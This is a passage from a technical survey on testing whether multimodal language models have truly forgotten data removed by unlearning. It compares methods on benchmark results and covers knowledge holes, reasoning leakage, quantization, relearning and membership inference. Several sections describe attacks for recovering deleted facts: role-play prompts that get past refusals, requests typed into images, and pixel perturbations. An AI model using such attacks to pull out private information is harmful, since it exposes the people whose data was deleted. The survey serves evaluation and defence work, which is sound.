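| Gradient difference | 0.682 | 0.769 | 0.543 | 0.673 |
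| NPO | 0.312 | 0.409 | 0.130 | 0.137 |
| KL minimization | 0.555 | 0.732 | 0.516 | 0.619 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.197 | 0.630 | 0.580 | 0.668 |
| MANU | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.451 | 0.519 |

NPO lowered scores on the facts to keep about as much as scores on the facts to forget. Its learning rate was ten times that of gradient difference, so a lower rate might have done less harm. MMUnlearner, from Huo and colleagues, looks like the best of the six methods on Qwen, but the model's multiple-choice accuracy on the facts to forget rose from 62.48% to 67.85%, so it could still recognize facts that it no longer wrote in its answers. MMUnlearner changed almost nothing on Gemma.

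Part of the difficulty comes from the training objective. Gradient difference treats the forget and retain examples as two separate pools and never compares two facts about one person. Guang and colleagues add a term that does:

$$\max\left(0,\; m - (\ell(f) - \ell(r))\right).$$

For a fact to forget, $f$, and a fact to keep, $r$, $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, so a higher value means a less likely answer. The penalty is the margin, $m = 1.5$, minus the gap $\ell(f) - \ell(r)$, and it is zero once the gap reaches 1.5. If $\ell$ is 0.9 for Salo's address, the fact to forget, and 0.4 for his beekeeping, the fact to keep, the gap is 0.5 and the penalty is 1.0.

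With this term, gradient difference lowered Qwen's multiple-choice accuracy on the forget facts to 23.48% instead of 58.86%. Written answers about the retained facts scored 0.742 with images, the same as before unlearning, and 0.752 in text, down from 0.776. Partial deletion is therefore possible to a considerable degree, at least for famous people and for preferences guessed by language models. Guang and colleagues acknowledge that real users might choose differently.

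### Similar people and tasks

A method that makes the model more likely to refuse questions about Salo's face may also affect its answers about other men with grey beards. If the model refuses more often for people who share his trade, town or appearance than for people picked at random, that suggests the resemblance is causing the refusals.

Harmless questions can also resemble the target in the form of the answer they need. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found that text-only models could lose harmless knowledge after unlearning without a corresponding fall on standard benchmarks. They call these losses knowledge holes. Their preprint, *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), counts a question as revealing a hole only if it is well formed, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget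 set does not contain the information needed to answer it. The researchers search for such questions close to the forgotten material. To find more distant ones, they also train a question generator by reinforcement learning, using the unlearned model's replies as feedback.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for knowledge holes in models that had unlearned dangerous content. The forget set came from SafeEraser, a benchmark of unsafe questions about images, in six categories including weapons and fraud. The retain set consisted of school science questions.

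The researchers built their test by having GPT-4o reduce a forget-set answer to its basic structure, such as a numbered list of steps or a phrase like "fill A with B". GPT-4o then wrote a question that used this structure for something harmless. In one example, a user has considered hitting the lid of a stubborn jar with a wooden spoon and prying at the rim with a butter knife, and asks for other ways to open it. To vary the questions, the researchers paired 15 subject areas with 10 kinds of task. They checked all 800 questions by hand.

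GPT-4o counted refusals and graded each answer from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, alongside scores on three general benchmarks. MMVet tests combined skills, POPE tests whether a model can identify the objects in a picture, and VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

| Model | Successful harmful requests | MMVet | POPE | VizWiz | Refused harmless questions | Answer quality |
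|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.00% | 23.80 | 84.70 | 39.56 | 1.25% | 7.17 |
| KL minimization | 60.30% | 24.19 | 84.21 | 42.70 | 0.83% | 2.85 |
| RMU | 0.00% | 25.32 | 84.54 | 31.69 | 2.92% | 1.47 |
| Refusal training | 5.43% | 23.39 | 82.64 | 29.13 | 32.50% | 3.96 |
| NPO | 0.00% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00% | 1.00 |

NPO destroyed the model, and any of the benchmarks would have shown it. The damage from RMU is harder to detect. RMU stopped every harmful request and kept MMVet and POPE scores at about their original levels, but it reduced the quality of answers to harmless questions almost to the bottom of the scale. The RMU model refused only 2.92% of these questions, so it was mostly giving bad answers. After refusal training, the model refused almost a third of them. An evaluator who reports only refusals would miss the damage from RMU.

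You et al. describe the holes as a systematic consequence of unlearning. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, RMU lowered answer quality from 7.19 to 1.19, and refusal training lowered it to 2.67. KL minimization left it at 7.13 but failed to reduce harmful answers. On LLaVA, KL minimization damaged harmless answers while removing very little.

It is less clear why the holes occur. The 800 questions call for instructions, lists and explanations, whereas POPE needs only a yes or no and VizWiz usually a few words. The models may therefore have lost the ability to write longer answers of any kind, especially as their retain set was limited to science questions. A control group of long answers that share no patterns with the forget set would show whether the loss is general or limited to those patterns. Human raters should also check the quality grades, because You et al. report over 95% agreement between GPT-4o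 and people on its yes-or-no judgments but give no such figure for the 1-to-10 scale.

You et al. propose a repair, SPAR, that shields common sentence patterns from the forget loss and gives the model extra practice on them. On LLaVA, it blocked all the harmful requests and kept answer quality at 7.07. On the Qwen model, quality was 7.16, but the share of successful harmful requests rose from 17.00% to 80.33%. You et al. suspect that SPAR treated the model's refusal phrases as common patterns and so shielded them from the forget loss. Their questions also focus on wording, so they do not test whether a model that has unlearned pictures of weapons gets worse at recognising tools or sports equipment.

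### Why retain scores can rise

Retain scores can rise even on the held-out questions from Chew and colleagues, because methods such as gradient difference practise the same facts in training. Their scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on retained concepts, before and after gradient difference, move in opposite directions:

| Input | Multiple choice | Fill-in | Written answer (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 72.29 → 48.49 | 40.38 → 54.61 | 13.26 → 34.18 |
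| Text | 80.00 → 69.29 | 65.79 → 87.52 | 68.81 → 81.50 |

After unlearning, the model scored almost 24 points lower on multiple-choice questions with images, but the average of the six scores rises from 56.8 to 62.6. The average alone would therefore suggest that unlearning had improved the model. Gradient ascent, which has no retain training, left that multiple-choice score higher, at 60.97%, but reduced fill-in accuracy on image questions to 18.97%.

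The gains most likely come from additional training. The original model answered fewer than half of the fill-in questions with images correctly, so it had room to learn the facts and the expected wording. Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, started at 76.39% on those questions and dropped to 58.62% after gradient difference.

The drop in multiple-choice accuracy on retained concepts may be a side effect of training the model to forget. After gradient difference, LLaVA correctly answered only 4.33% of the multiple-choice forget questions with images and none of the text-only ones. These scores are far below chance, so the method may have taught the model to avoid naming any option, and this could have carried over to questions about retained concepts.

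To measure damage separately from the gains of training on the retain set, the evaluator can train a second copy of the original model on that set alone, with the same settings and number of steps. If that copy scored 70% on the fill-in questions with images, the unlearned model's 54.61% would be a loss of about 15 points, even though it is 14 points above the original model's score. Chew and colleagues don't report such a control.

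Questions about people outside the forget and retain sets, such as the celebrities in MLLMU-Bench, offer another check, but those scores can also rise. In Ding and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMUnlearner lowered multiple-choice accuracy on retained people from 68.30% to 60.33% and raised it on celebrities from 68.67% to 72.37%. The model is unlikely to have learned new facts about the celebrities, but it may have become better at answering in the required format, so increases need as much scrutiny as decreases.

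### What an average over general benchmarks hides

A general test might have 1,000 questions, 20 of them about musical instruments. Before unlearning, the model answers 16 of those 20 correctly and 686 of the other 980, for a total of 70.2%. Making the model forget a piano tuner damages its knowledge of instruments, and it now answers only 2 of the 20 correctly.

| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
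| Musical instruments (20) | 80% | 10% |
| Everything else (980) | 70% | 70% |
| Total (1,000) | 70.2% | 68.8% |

The total falls by 1.4 points, which a reader could dismiss as noise. If the model gained 14 correct answers elsewhere, the total wouldn't change. If the score were averaged over ten benchmarks of this size, and only one had questions about instruments, the fall would shrink to 0.14 points.

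When Guang and colleagues used NPO to make Qwen3-VL-8B forget 30% of the public figures in their study, its MMBench accuracy fell only from 90.07% to 89.53%. But its ROUGE-L score for written answers to image questions about the people it was supposed to remember fell from 0.714 to 0.242. MMBench accuracy reflected almost none of this loss because the benchmark wasn't designed to test biographies.

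A model can keep the facts it was meant to retain and still lose general skills. In selective deletion on Gemma3-12B, gradient difference left the retain score almost unchanged (0.679 before, 0.676 after), but MMBench accuracy dropped by 20 points. The method had trained on the retained facts and had no comparable protection for general skills. Neither measure can replace the other, and a report should give the largest loss in any category next to the average.

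### Fluency and reasoning

A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly even when it can no longer write a coherent sentence. After gradient ascent for personalized deletion, Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 89.62% on MMBench and 56.53% on image-based multiple-choice questions about retained facts. When it had to write answers to the same kind of question, its score fell from 0.742 to 0.031. Evaluators should have the model write full answers, count the empty, repetitive and garbled ones, and have people or a judge model rate the rest for readability.

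Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a deleted fact can also appear there. A model might reason that the man in the portrait is Henrik Salo, who lives in Tampere, and then answer "I do not know". To detect this, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) extend MLLMU-Bench into RMLLMU-Bench in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote reasoning steps for the benchmark's questions, a smaller Gemini model checked them, and human experts reviewed the result. RMLLMU-Bench also adds two metrics.

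Reasoning information leakage (RIL) measures how often the reasoning gives away the target:

$$\text{RIL} = \alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{explicit}}}{N_{\text{total}}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{N_{\text{implicit}}}{N_{\text{total}}}.$$

$N_{\text{explicit}}$ is the number of reasoning samples that contain the forgotten detail word for word. $N_{\text{implicit}}$ is the number in which a judge model finds the detail stated or implied, such as "a Finnish city known for its saunas" for Tampere. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. If 30 of 100 samples contain "Tampere" and the judge flags 50, RIL is 40%. A sample must be able to count in both groups, because otherwise RIL could never exceed 50%, and the original models score around 80%.

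Reasoning capability retention (RCR) measures how often the model's explanations about other people are still supported by the evidence. A judge model checks each explanation three times, and RCR is the share of explanations that pass at least twice. Repeating the check reduces random errors, but not mistakes the judge makes every time.

The table gives selected results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a 5% forget set.

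| Method | Forget, multiple choice | Forget, RIL | Retain, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 60.70% | 82.40% | 54.10% |
| Gradient ascent | 54.40% | 73.20% | 49.10% |
| MMUnlearner | 56.80% | 75.90% | 53.00% |
| MANU | 55.20% | 76.50% | 51.20% |
| R²MU | 57.00% | 66.20% | 52.80% |
| R-MUSE | 32.50% | 48.20% | 54.00% |

R²MU, a method designed for text-only reasoning models, disturbs the model's internal states while it reasons. It reduced leakage more than the other existing methods shown here, and accuracy on retained people barely changed. But Li and colleagues found that it severely damaged the model's reasoning, often making the model repeat words such as "wait". Only RCR and reading the explanations would reveal this damage, because the model could still choose the right option.

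Li and colleagues' own method, R-MUSE, pushes the model's internal states towards refusal as it answers a question that seems to concern the forget set. It leaves out the part of the push that would interfere with step-by-step reasoning. Without this protection, accuracy on retained people fell from 54.0% to 34.0%. When the researchers based the push on final answers alone, RIL on the forget set was 76.0% instead of 48.2%, so suppressing an answer does little to keep the fact out of the reasoning.

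As with other forgetting metrics, zero isn't necessarily the right target for RIL, because the judge could count a guess that Salo lives in Finland, based only on his name, as a leak. R-MUSE also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the added steering gets the original model, with all its information about Salo.

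## Testing whether forgetting lasts

An unlearned model can fail every question about Henrik Salo in the original test and still give out his address later. This can happen when a user shows it another photograph or rewords the question, or after an engineer compresses the model for a cheaper machine, trains it on new data, or runs the next person's deletion request on it. Robustness tests make such changes deliberately and measure forgetting again. Two other tests look for traces of Salo in the model's internal states or in the probabilities it assigns, without making any changes.

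| What changes | Test | What a pass supports | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Rewordings, hints, adversarial prompts | Forgetting doesn't depend on one wording | The same change to retained questions, and the same questions to the retain-only reference |
| The picture | New pictures, altered pixels | Forgetting doesn't depend on one image | As above |
| The weights, without new data | Quantization | Rounding the weights doesn't bring the facts back | Quantized copies of both reference models |
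| The weights, with new data | Relearning | The model learns the facts no faster than one that never knew them | The retain-only reference with identical training |
| The weights, through more unlearning | Later deletions | Earlier deletions still hold | Retained questions from each earlier stage |
| Nothing | Linear probe | A simple classifier can't read the fact at that layer | Random labels and the retain-only reference |
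| Nothing | Membership inference | The deleted examples don't stand out | Similar examples that no model trained on, and the retain-only reference |

### Two controls

Suppose an engineer quantizes the unlearned model, and its accuracy on questions about Salo rises from 10% to 25%. If its accuracy on similar questions about retained people stays at 60%, quantization brought back something specific to Salo. If accuracy on those questions also rises, from 60% to 75%, the model probably got better at answering questions in general, for instance because it now picks an option more often.

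Chen and colleagues measure recovery as the rise in accuracy on the forget questions, and recommend reporting the change on matched retained questions beside it. An evaluator can subtract one from the other. With $M_u$ for the unlearned model, $M_a$ for the same model after the change, and $A_f$ and $A_r$ for accuracy on forget and retained questions,

$$R_{\text{net}} = [A_f(M_a) - A_f(M_u)] - [A_r(M_a) - A_r(M_u)].$$

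This gives 15 points in the first case and 0 in the second. The retained questions should match the questions about Salo in input, format and how common the answer is. The retained score also needs room to rise, since a score of 98% can't go up by 15 points. One solution is to use retained facts that the original model knew and the unlearned model now gets wrong. If the model recovers those as readily as Salo's facts, the change repaired general damage. A net recovery of 0 still doesn't show that the model has forgotten Salo, because it now answers 25% of the questions about Salo, whatever the cause.

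A relearning test needs another control because any working model can learn where Salo lives by training on the answer. The evaluator trains the retain-only reference on the same examples, with the same learning rate and number of steps, and compares how fast it and the unlearned model improve. The figures in this example are percentages of correct answers about Salo.

| Training steps | 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
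|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 5 | 45 | 70 | 95 |
| Retain-only reference | 5 | 12 | 30 | 94 |

The two models look the same after 100 steps, but after 10 steps the unlearned model has gained 40 points and the reference model 7. This suggests that the unlearned model still held much of the knowledge. If both had gained about 7 points, the result would be consistent with removal.

Chen and colleagues specify a stricter version, which trains on related material that never includes the tested answers. For example, the evaluator might train both models on the fact that Salo keeps bees and then ask where he lives. The reference model can't learn "Tampere" from beekeeping, so if only the unlearned model got better at answering, that would be strong evidence that it still contained the fact.

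Slow relearning is evidence of lasting forgetting only if the model still works. A collapsed model may relearn slowly because it can hardly learn or answer anything, so this test also needs to include the retained questions.

### Changing the question

In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 13 unlearning methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They chose ten celebrities the model already recognised, three to forget and seven to retain, with 500 photographs of each. They asked the model for the person's name in two wordings, and in a third test asked whether the person was, for example, Alex Ferguson. In a fourth test, they put a vague description before the question, such as that the man is a veteran football coach.

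The table gives the percentage of test photographs for which the model gave or confirmed the right name, with forgotten people before the slash and retained people after it. RAZOR edits layers that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. SLUG changes one layer in one step. HFRU trains only the image encoder, first on wrong labels and then with rewards for answers that avoid the target.

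| Method | Name | Name, reworded | Yes or no | Name, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 77.3 / 81.1 | 83.0 / 81.1 | 98.0 / 99.1 | 89.7 / 95.0 |
| RMU | 46.0 / 40.6 | 2.0 / 4.1 | 76.7 / 94.3 | 79.3 / 79.9 |
| RAZOR | 6.0 / 40.3 | 7.0 / 41.0 | 93.0 / 95.0 | 15.0 / 65.6 |
| SLUG | 4.3 / 21.3 | 25.3 / 49.0 | 88.7 / 95.0 | 32.7 / 57.9 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.0 / 86.9 | 0.0 / 91.4 | 41.0 / 99.3 | 0.0 / 96.7 |
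| HFRU | 0.3 / 99.1 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 4.0 / 99.4 | 0.3 / 99.9 |

After unlearning with RMU, the model still named the forgotten people correctly in 46% of the photographs when asked the original question. An evaluator who asked only the reworded question would find almost complete forgetting. The rewording also cut the score for retained people from 40.6% to 4.1%, so little of the difference is specific to the three forgotten people.

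The hints made it easier to name anybody, whether forgotten or retained. For RMU, the hint raised the score by 33 points for forgotten people and by 39 points for retained ones, and SLUG and RAZOR show the same pattern. Lin and colleagues conclude from the hints that forgotten associations can return, but the retained scores give no evidence that the hints specifically undid the unlearning. RMU's forgetting still failed, since its model named the forgotten people in 79.3% of the photographs. Some of those names could be guesses from the description, and repeating the question with a stranger's photograph would show how many.

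The yes-or-no results have a different weakness. The name in every question was correct, so a model that always answered yes would seem to remember everybody. Asking whether a photo of a stranger shows Alex Ferguson would expose this. RAZOR's 93% could come from knowledge, a tendency to answer yes, or both. HFRU did best on all four tests, but the researchers who ran them also proposed HFRU, and three forgotten people are a small sample.

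Multiple-choice questions also show the model the answer. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) built *OFFSIDE*, a benchmark based on football transfer rumours, with 15,680 question-and-answer records about 80 Premier League players. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models on true facts and rumours, then used five methods to remove what the models had learned from the rumour pictures. On the 7-billion-parameter model, KL minimization cut the score for written answers, an average of ROUGE and BLEU, from 0.974 to 0.032, but multiple-choice accuracy went from 64.4% to 65.0%. The model had scored 49.4% before training on this material, so it seems to have kept the whole gain and only stopped writing the answers.

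All five methods failed another test, in which the picture itself shows the rumour. A model can repeat what it sees in a picture without remembering it, so failing this test is weak evidence that unlearning failed unless the retain-only reference passes.

Some adversarial prompts are designed to stop a model from refusing, for example through role play. Others present the request as an image of typed text, where safeguards trained on ordinary text may not apply. Chen and colleagues count either attack as successful only if the model gives the correct answer it was supposed to forget, since a wrong answer doesn't reveal the forgotten information even if the model cooperates.

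The retain-only reference matters here because correct guesses also count as successes. In Chen and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the fine-tuned model answered correctly under adversarial text prompts 26.0% of the time, compared with 20.3% for the retain-only reference. The NPO model's rate was 19.3%, slightly below the reference, so it is no sign of leftover knowledge. With typed images, the NPO model answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 7% for the reference. That gap is more worrying, although the fine-tuned model, which had unlearned nothing, reached only 14%.

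### Changing the picture

*Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, Sung and colleagues, 2025), an early study of this kind, used a benchmark called UnLOK-VQA to test six unlearning objectives, which it calls defences, against seven attacks. Four attacks needed access to the model's internals, and three used only its inputs and outputs. Attacks that combined picture and text recovered more than attacks that used either alone. The most effective defence removed information about the answer from the model's internal states. Larger models resisted the attacks better.

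UnLOK-VQA also supplies new pictures that keep what the question depends on, and groups them by how similar they are to the original. For Salo, an easy variant might be the same portrait in different light, and a harder one might be a photograph of him at a piano. An evaluator should report each group separately, because good results on near-copies can hide failures on the harder pictures.

Chen and colleagues ran a test of this type on MLLMU-Bench. With the new pictures, the retain-only reference answered 33.3% of questions correctly and the fine-tuned model 31.2%. Because the model trained on the facts did no better than the one that wasn't, the test can't detect whether a model has learned them. The lower scores of NPO (25.3%) and gradient difference (16.7%) look better than either reference's, but the published figures fit 48 questions for the references and 300 for the unlearned models,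 so the two groups may not have answered the same questions.

A stronger attack changes pixels in ways a person would hardly notice, to push the model towards the forgotten answers. The attacker calculates the change on some pictures and the evaluator tests it on others. The attack succeeded on 70.8% of questions with the fine-tuned model and 56.2% with the retain-only reference. The reference never learned the facts, so more than half of the questions can count as recovered when there was nothing to recover. The attack also succeeded on 70.8% of questions with RMU's model. The figures suggest that the test had 48 questions, which would put RMU's model only 7 questions above the reference, a gap that chance could easily produce.

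### Quantization

Quantization to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, rounding turns both into 0.3 and erases the change. A move to 0.36 would still leave a difference, because 0.36 rounds to 0.4. Methods that try to protect other knowledge tend to make small changes, so rounding is more likely to erase their effect.

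Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantizing a text-only model can restore knowledge it had unlearned. With unlearning methods that also protect utility, models retained an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. A developer could therefore approve a model at full precision and then release a quantized copy that has regained most of the deleted knowledge.

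The multimodal results from Chen and colleagues are less dramatic. The table gives their forgetting score on MLLMU-Bench, which is the part of forget quality based on accuracy and ROUGE-L. A drop in this score suggests that forgotten answers are returning. The first column is derived from their detailed results on forget and held-out questions.

| Model | Full precision | After 4-bit quantization | After relearning |
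|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, before unlearning | 0.783 | 0.752 | 0.759 |
| Retain-only reference | 0.769 | 0.768 | 0.760 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Gradient difference | 0.902 | 0.915 | 0.772 |
| KL minimization | 0.767 | 0.727 | 0.780 |
| NPO | 0.798 | 0.838 | 0.786 |
| RMU | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.800 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.805 | 0.906 | 0.794 |
| MANU | 0.717 | 0.866 | 0.666 |

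RMU's score fell most, by 0.056, but the fine-tuned model's also fell, by 0.031, even though it had no forgotten knowledge to recover. (If the later scores cover only the forget questions and not the held-out ones, RMU's score fell by only about 0.03.) The scores for NPO, MMUnlearner and MANU rose, meaning the quantized models answered fewer questions correctly. Quantization may have made them worse at answering overall, but Chen and colleagues don't report retained scores after quantization that would confirm this.

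These results don't contradict the text-only finding. At full precision, the fine-tuned model's forgetting score is only 0.014 higher than the retain-only reference's, so by this measure there was almost no knowledge for quantization to restore. A fair test would need facts that the model had learned thoroughly, such as those in ReMem.

Quantization affected probability-based measures more. In Chen and colleagues' test of metrics, forgetting scores based on ROUGE-L kept 99% of their value after quantization, compared with 93% for those based on answer probability and 70% for those based on the Jensen–Shannon distance. Quantization changed the models in ways that their written answers barely reflected, although general damage to a model can also increase the Jensen–Shannon distance. Because quantization procedures round differently, an evaluator should test the one that the developer will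 use and keep target examples out of any data used to calibrate it.

### Relearning

The last column of the table shows why both controls are necessary. After relearning, gradient difference's score fell by 0.130, while the retain-only reference's fell by 0.009. The larger drop could mean that the gradient difference model quickly recovered forgotten facts. It could also reflect a restored ability to answer multiple-choice questions, because the model had stopped choosing options in most of them, including those about retained people. Brief training could have restored that ability and moved the score to 0.772, close to the reference's 0.760, without restoring any facts. Testing the model on questions about retained people after relearning would distinguish between the two explanations. Gradient ascent passes the relearning test almost perfectly because its model still can't answer the questions.

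Lin and colleagues trained their unlearned models again on between 1% and 100% of the forget photographs, using the original model's answers as labels. The table gives the percentage of test photographs in which each model then named the person correctly, again with the figure for forgotten people before the slash.

| Method | No retraining | 1% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 4.3 / 21.3 | 87.0 / 82.0 | 96.7 / 89.4 | 97.0 / 59.7 |
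| HFRU | 0.3 / 99.1 | 15.7 / 99.9 | 8.0 / 99.4 | 96.7 / 47.0 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.0 / 86.9 | 0.3 / 85.9 | 0.0 / 98.0 | 45.3 / 87.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 / 4.7 | 0.3 / 1.7 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

Training on 1%, about a dozen photographs, raised SLUG's score for forgotten people by 83 points. Its score for retained people, who weren't in those photographs, also rose by 61 points, so most of what returned was a general ability to name people. HFRU's score for forgotten people rose from 0.3% to 15.7% while its retained score barely changed, so its smaller recovery was specific to the forgotten people. NPO appears to resist recovery only because the model has collapsed.

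Forgetting lasted longest with MMUnlearner. Lin and colleagues say it declined after training on 50% of the photographs, although the model already named forgotten people in 45.3% of cases after training on 25%. Forgetting weakened much sooner on yes-or-no questions. Training on 1% of the photographs raised the rate at which the model confirmed forgotten names from 41% to 75%.

These figures don't show whether the models relearned the three people faster than a model that had never learned about them. No such model exists for celebrities learned in pre-training. The evaluator could instead teach the unlearned model three unfamiliar faces, using the same number of photographs, and measure how quickly it learns them. If it learns the strangers after 300 photographs but Alex Ferguson after 12, it had probably kept some of the old knowledge.

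Lin and colleagues also retrained the models on up to 1,000 images unrelated to the ten celebrities. The forgotten names didn't return, and performance on retained people got worse. This suggests that ordinary updates on unrelated data won't bring the names back, but it doesn't show what happens with related data that doesn't contain the answers, such as photographs of other football managers.

OFFSIDE comes closer to that case. After unlearning, Zheng and colleagues trained the models on a new picture of each player with the corrected transfer details, then asked about the rumour pictures again. These are the written-answer scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

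| Method | Forget, unlearned | Forget, after corrections | Retain, unlearned | Retain, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.974 | 0.576 | 0.946 | 0.548 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.616 | 0.584 | 0.632 | 0.554 |
| Gradient difference | 0.321 | 0.489 | 0.664 | 0.569 |
| KL minimization | 0.032 | 0.336 | 0.861 | 0.594 |
| Preference optimization | 0.117 | 0.567 | 0.914 | 0.538 |
| NPO | 0.545 | 0.527 | 0.571 | 0.503 |

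Zheng and colleagues conclude that the methods hid the rumours without removing them. Scores on the forget questions rose sharply for three of the methods while scores on retained questions fell, so a general improvement can't explain the rise.

However, the experiment's design could also explain this result. Every picture of a player comes with 14 questions, and 8 of them ask about facts such as height and nationality that are the same in all his pictures. The experiment treated all 14 as material to forget, and the corrections then taught the 8 shared answers again, which alone could bring back 57% of the forget answers. The corrected transfer details may also share much of their wording with the rumours, which would raise a score based on word overlap. Scoring the 6 transfer questions separately, and only on the detail that differs, would show whether the rumours themselves returned. Training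 a model that had never learned the rumours on the same corrections would show what score that training produces without them.

### Later deletions

Each new deletion request changes a model that earlier requests have already changed. *ICU-Bench* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to earlier deletions over a long series. It uses 1,000 synthetic medical reports and labour contracts, with 16,000 questions, and makes 100 successive deletions of seven people each. After each deletion, it tests the model on the seven people just deleted and everyone deleted before them. Every ten deletions, it also tests the model on retained people, including those from earlier stages.

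Each document appears in three forms: in full, with private fields masked, and as text-only questions. The masked and text-only forms matter most, because a model can read a diagnosis from the full page without having memorised it.

Wang, Mei and colleagues find that information removed earlier can become available again as deletions accumulate, even with methods that work well on the current request. Retained knowledge also declines over the series, and some methods keep their forget scores low only because the model is deteriorating overall. To detect this, a judge model rates the fluency of written answers from 0 to 2, whatever their content. If Salo were in the first group deleted, the developer would therefore have to ask the model about him after his own deletion and again after later ones, such as the tenth and the hundredth.

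They measure the stability of retained knowledge as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=2}^{B} |A_b - A_{b-1}|,$$

where $A_b$ is accuracy on the masked documents of retained people at checkpoint $b$, and $B$ is the number of checkpoints. Lower values mean more stability. A model that loses 2 points at every one of ten checkpoints after the first reading would score 2, and so would one that alternates between 80% and 78%. Over ten readings the steady loser falls from 80% to 62%, while the other ends within 2 points of where it began. The first and last accuracies therefore belong next to the RSR.

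### Looking for traces without changing anything

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal states as input. The evaluator feeds portraits of many people to the frozen model, trains the probe to predict each person's home town from the states at one layer, and then tests the probe on other people, including Salo. If the probe predicts Tampere for Salo much more often than chance, that layer contains information about his home town, even if the model's answers never mention it.

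A probe can also succeed because of something it learned from its training examples. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and a third on the states of the retain-only reference. A successful probe doesn't show that a user could get the fact out of the model, and an unsuccessful one rules out only a simple trace of the fact at the layer tested.

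In Chen and colleagues' own experiment, the probes found almost nothing in any model. On a scale where 1 means no recovery, the fine-tuned model scored 0.993 at layer 16 and 0.996 at layer 24, and the retain-only reference scored 0.984 and 0.993. The probes failed to find the facts even in the fine-tuned model, which had just trained on them, so similar scores for the unlearned models are not evidence that the facts were removed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test distinguished poorly between models.

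For membership inference, Chen and colleagues use five scores:

- LOSS is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on.
- ZLIB adjusts the loss for how far a standard program can compress the answer, since repetitive text is easy to predict anyway.
- Min-K% averages only the least likely 20% of the tokens.
- Min-K%++ does the same after comparing each token's probability with those of all the alternatives.
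- GradNorm measures how strongly the example would change the weights in one more training step. Familiar examples usually change them less.

In the earlier example, "Henrik Salo lives in Tampere", unlearning lowers the probability of "Tampere" from 0.30 to 0.03 and leaves the other four words at 0.95 each. Min-K% depends on "Tampere" alone, so it shows the change to the fact far more clearly than LOSS does, falling from −1.20 to −3.51 while LOSS falls from −0.28 to −0.74. None of the five scores can be computed from the model's written answers alone, and GradNorm requires the model's weights.

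The evaluator compares the deleted examples with similar ones that were never in the training data, rather than with retained examples, which the model trained on. The usual summary is the ROC-AUC, the probability that the attack scores a deleted example higher than a new one. Because an average can hide a few people whom an attacker could identify with near certainty, Chen and colleagues also recommend reporting how many members the attack finds at a very low false-positive rate.

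Their robustness score turns the AUC into

$$s = 1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|,$$

which is 1 at an AUC of 0.5 and 0 at an AUC of 0 or 1. But the retain-only reference scores only 0.456 on GradNorm, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.23 or 0.77. It never trained on the forget set, so the deleted and new examples must have differed in some other way. A successfully unlearned model should come close to that value and not to 1, as Chen and colleagues' own protocol requires.

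Gradient difference and NPO both score 0.000 on GradNorm, so somebody with access to the weights could perfectly separate the deleted examples from the new ones. Unlearning probably caused this, since lowering an answer's probability makes the gradient unusually large. In such a model, Salo's profile stands out because somebody tried to delete it. LOSS doesn't reveal the attempted deletion, since NPO scores 0.907 on it, between the fine-tuned model's 0.840 and the reference's 0.954.

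### What no finite set of tests can show

Recovering a fact once can disprove a claim that it is gone, provided that the controls rule out guessing and ordinary relearning, but no number of failed attempts can prove the claim. If none of 300 questions brings out Salo's address, and they are a random sample of the questions that users will ask, the model probably reveals it in response to fewer than 1% of such questions. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives 10,000 of them would still give out the address about 100 times. The estimate also does not cover an attacker who looks for the one wording that works, or a method that nobody has thought of yet.

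The formal criterion that Sarwar and colleagues use is far more demanding. It covers every measurable event in the model's weights and outputs together, while a test checks a few events in the outputs. Checking even one event precisely takes a lot of data. Suppose a retrained model outputs "Tampere" 5% of the time and an unlearned one 6.5%. Telling these rates apart reliably takes about 3,800 independent answers from each model. The criterion also accounts for the randomness of training and unlearning, so the evaluator would have to repeat both processes, not just sample thousands of answers from one pair of models. Only a mathematical proof about the unlearning procedure could cover all the events.

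## Measuring computational cost

To delete Henrik Salo from a model, a developer needs time on accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), memory and training data. Some methods also slow down every answer the model gives afterwards. Papers often report the resources used in one successful run, but the developer also needs resources for the earlier trials and for the next person's deletion request.

| Cost | What to record | What is easy to leave out |
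|---|---|---|
| Accelerator time | Number of chips multiplied by hours of use | Failed runs and evaluation |
| Peak memory | Highest use on each chip and in total | A second model held in memory for comparison |
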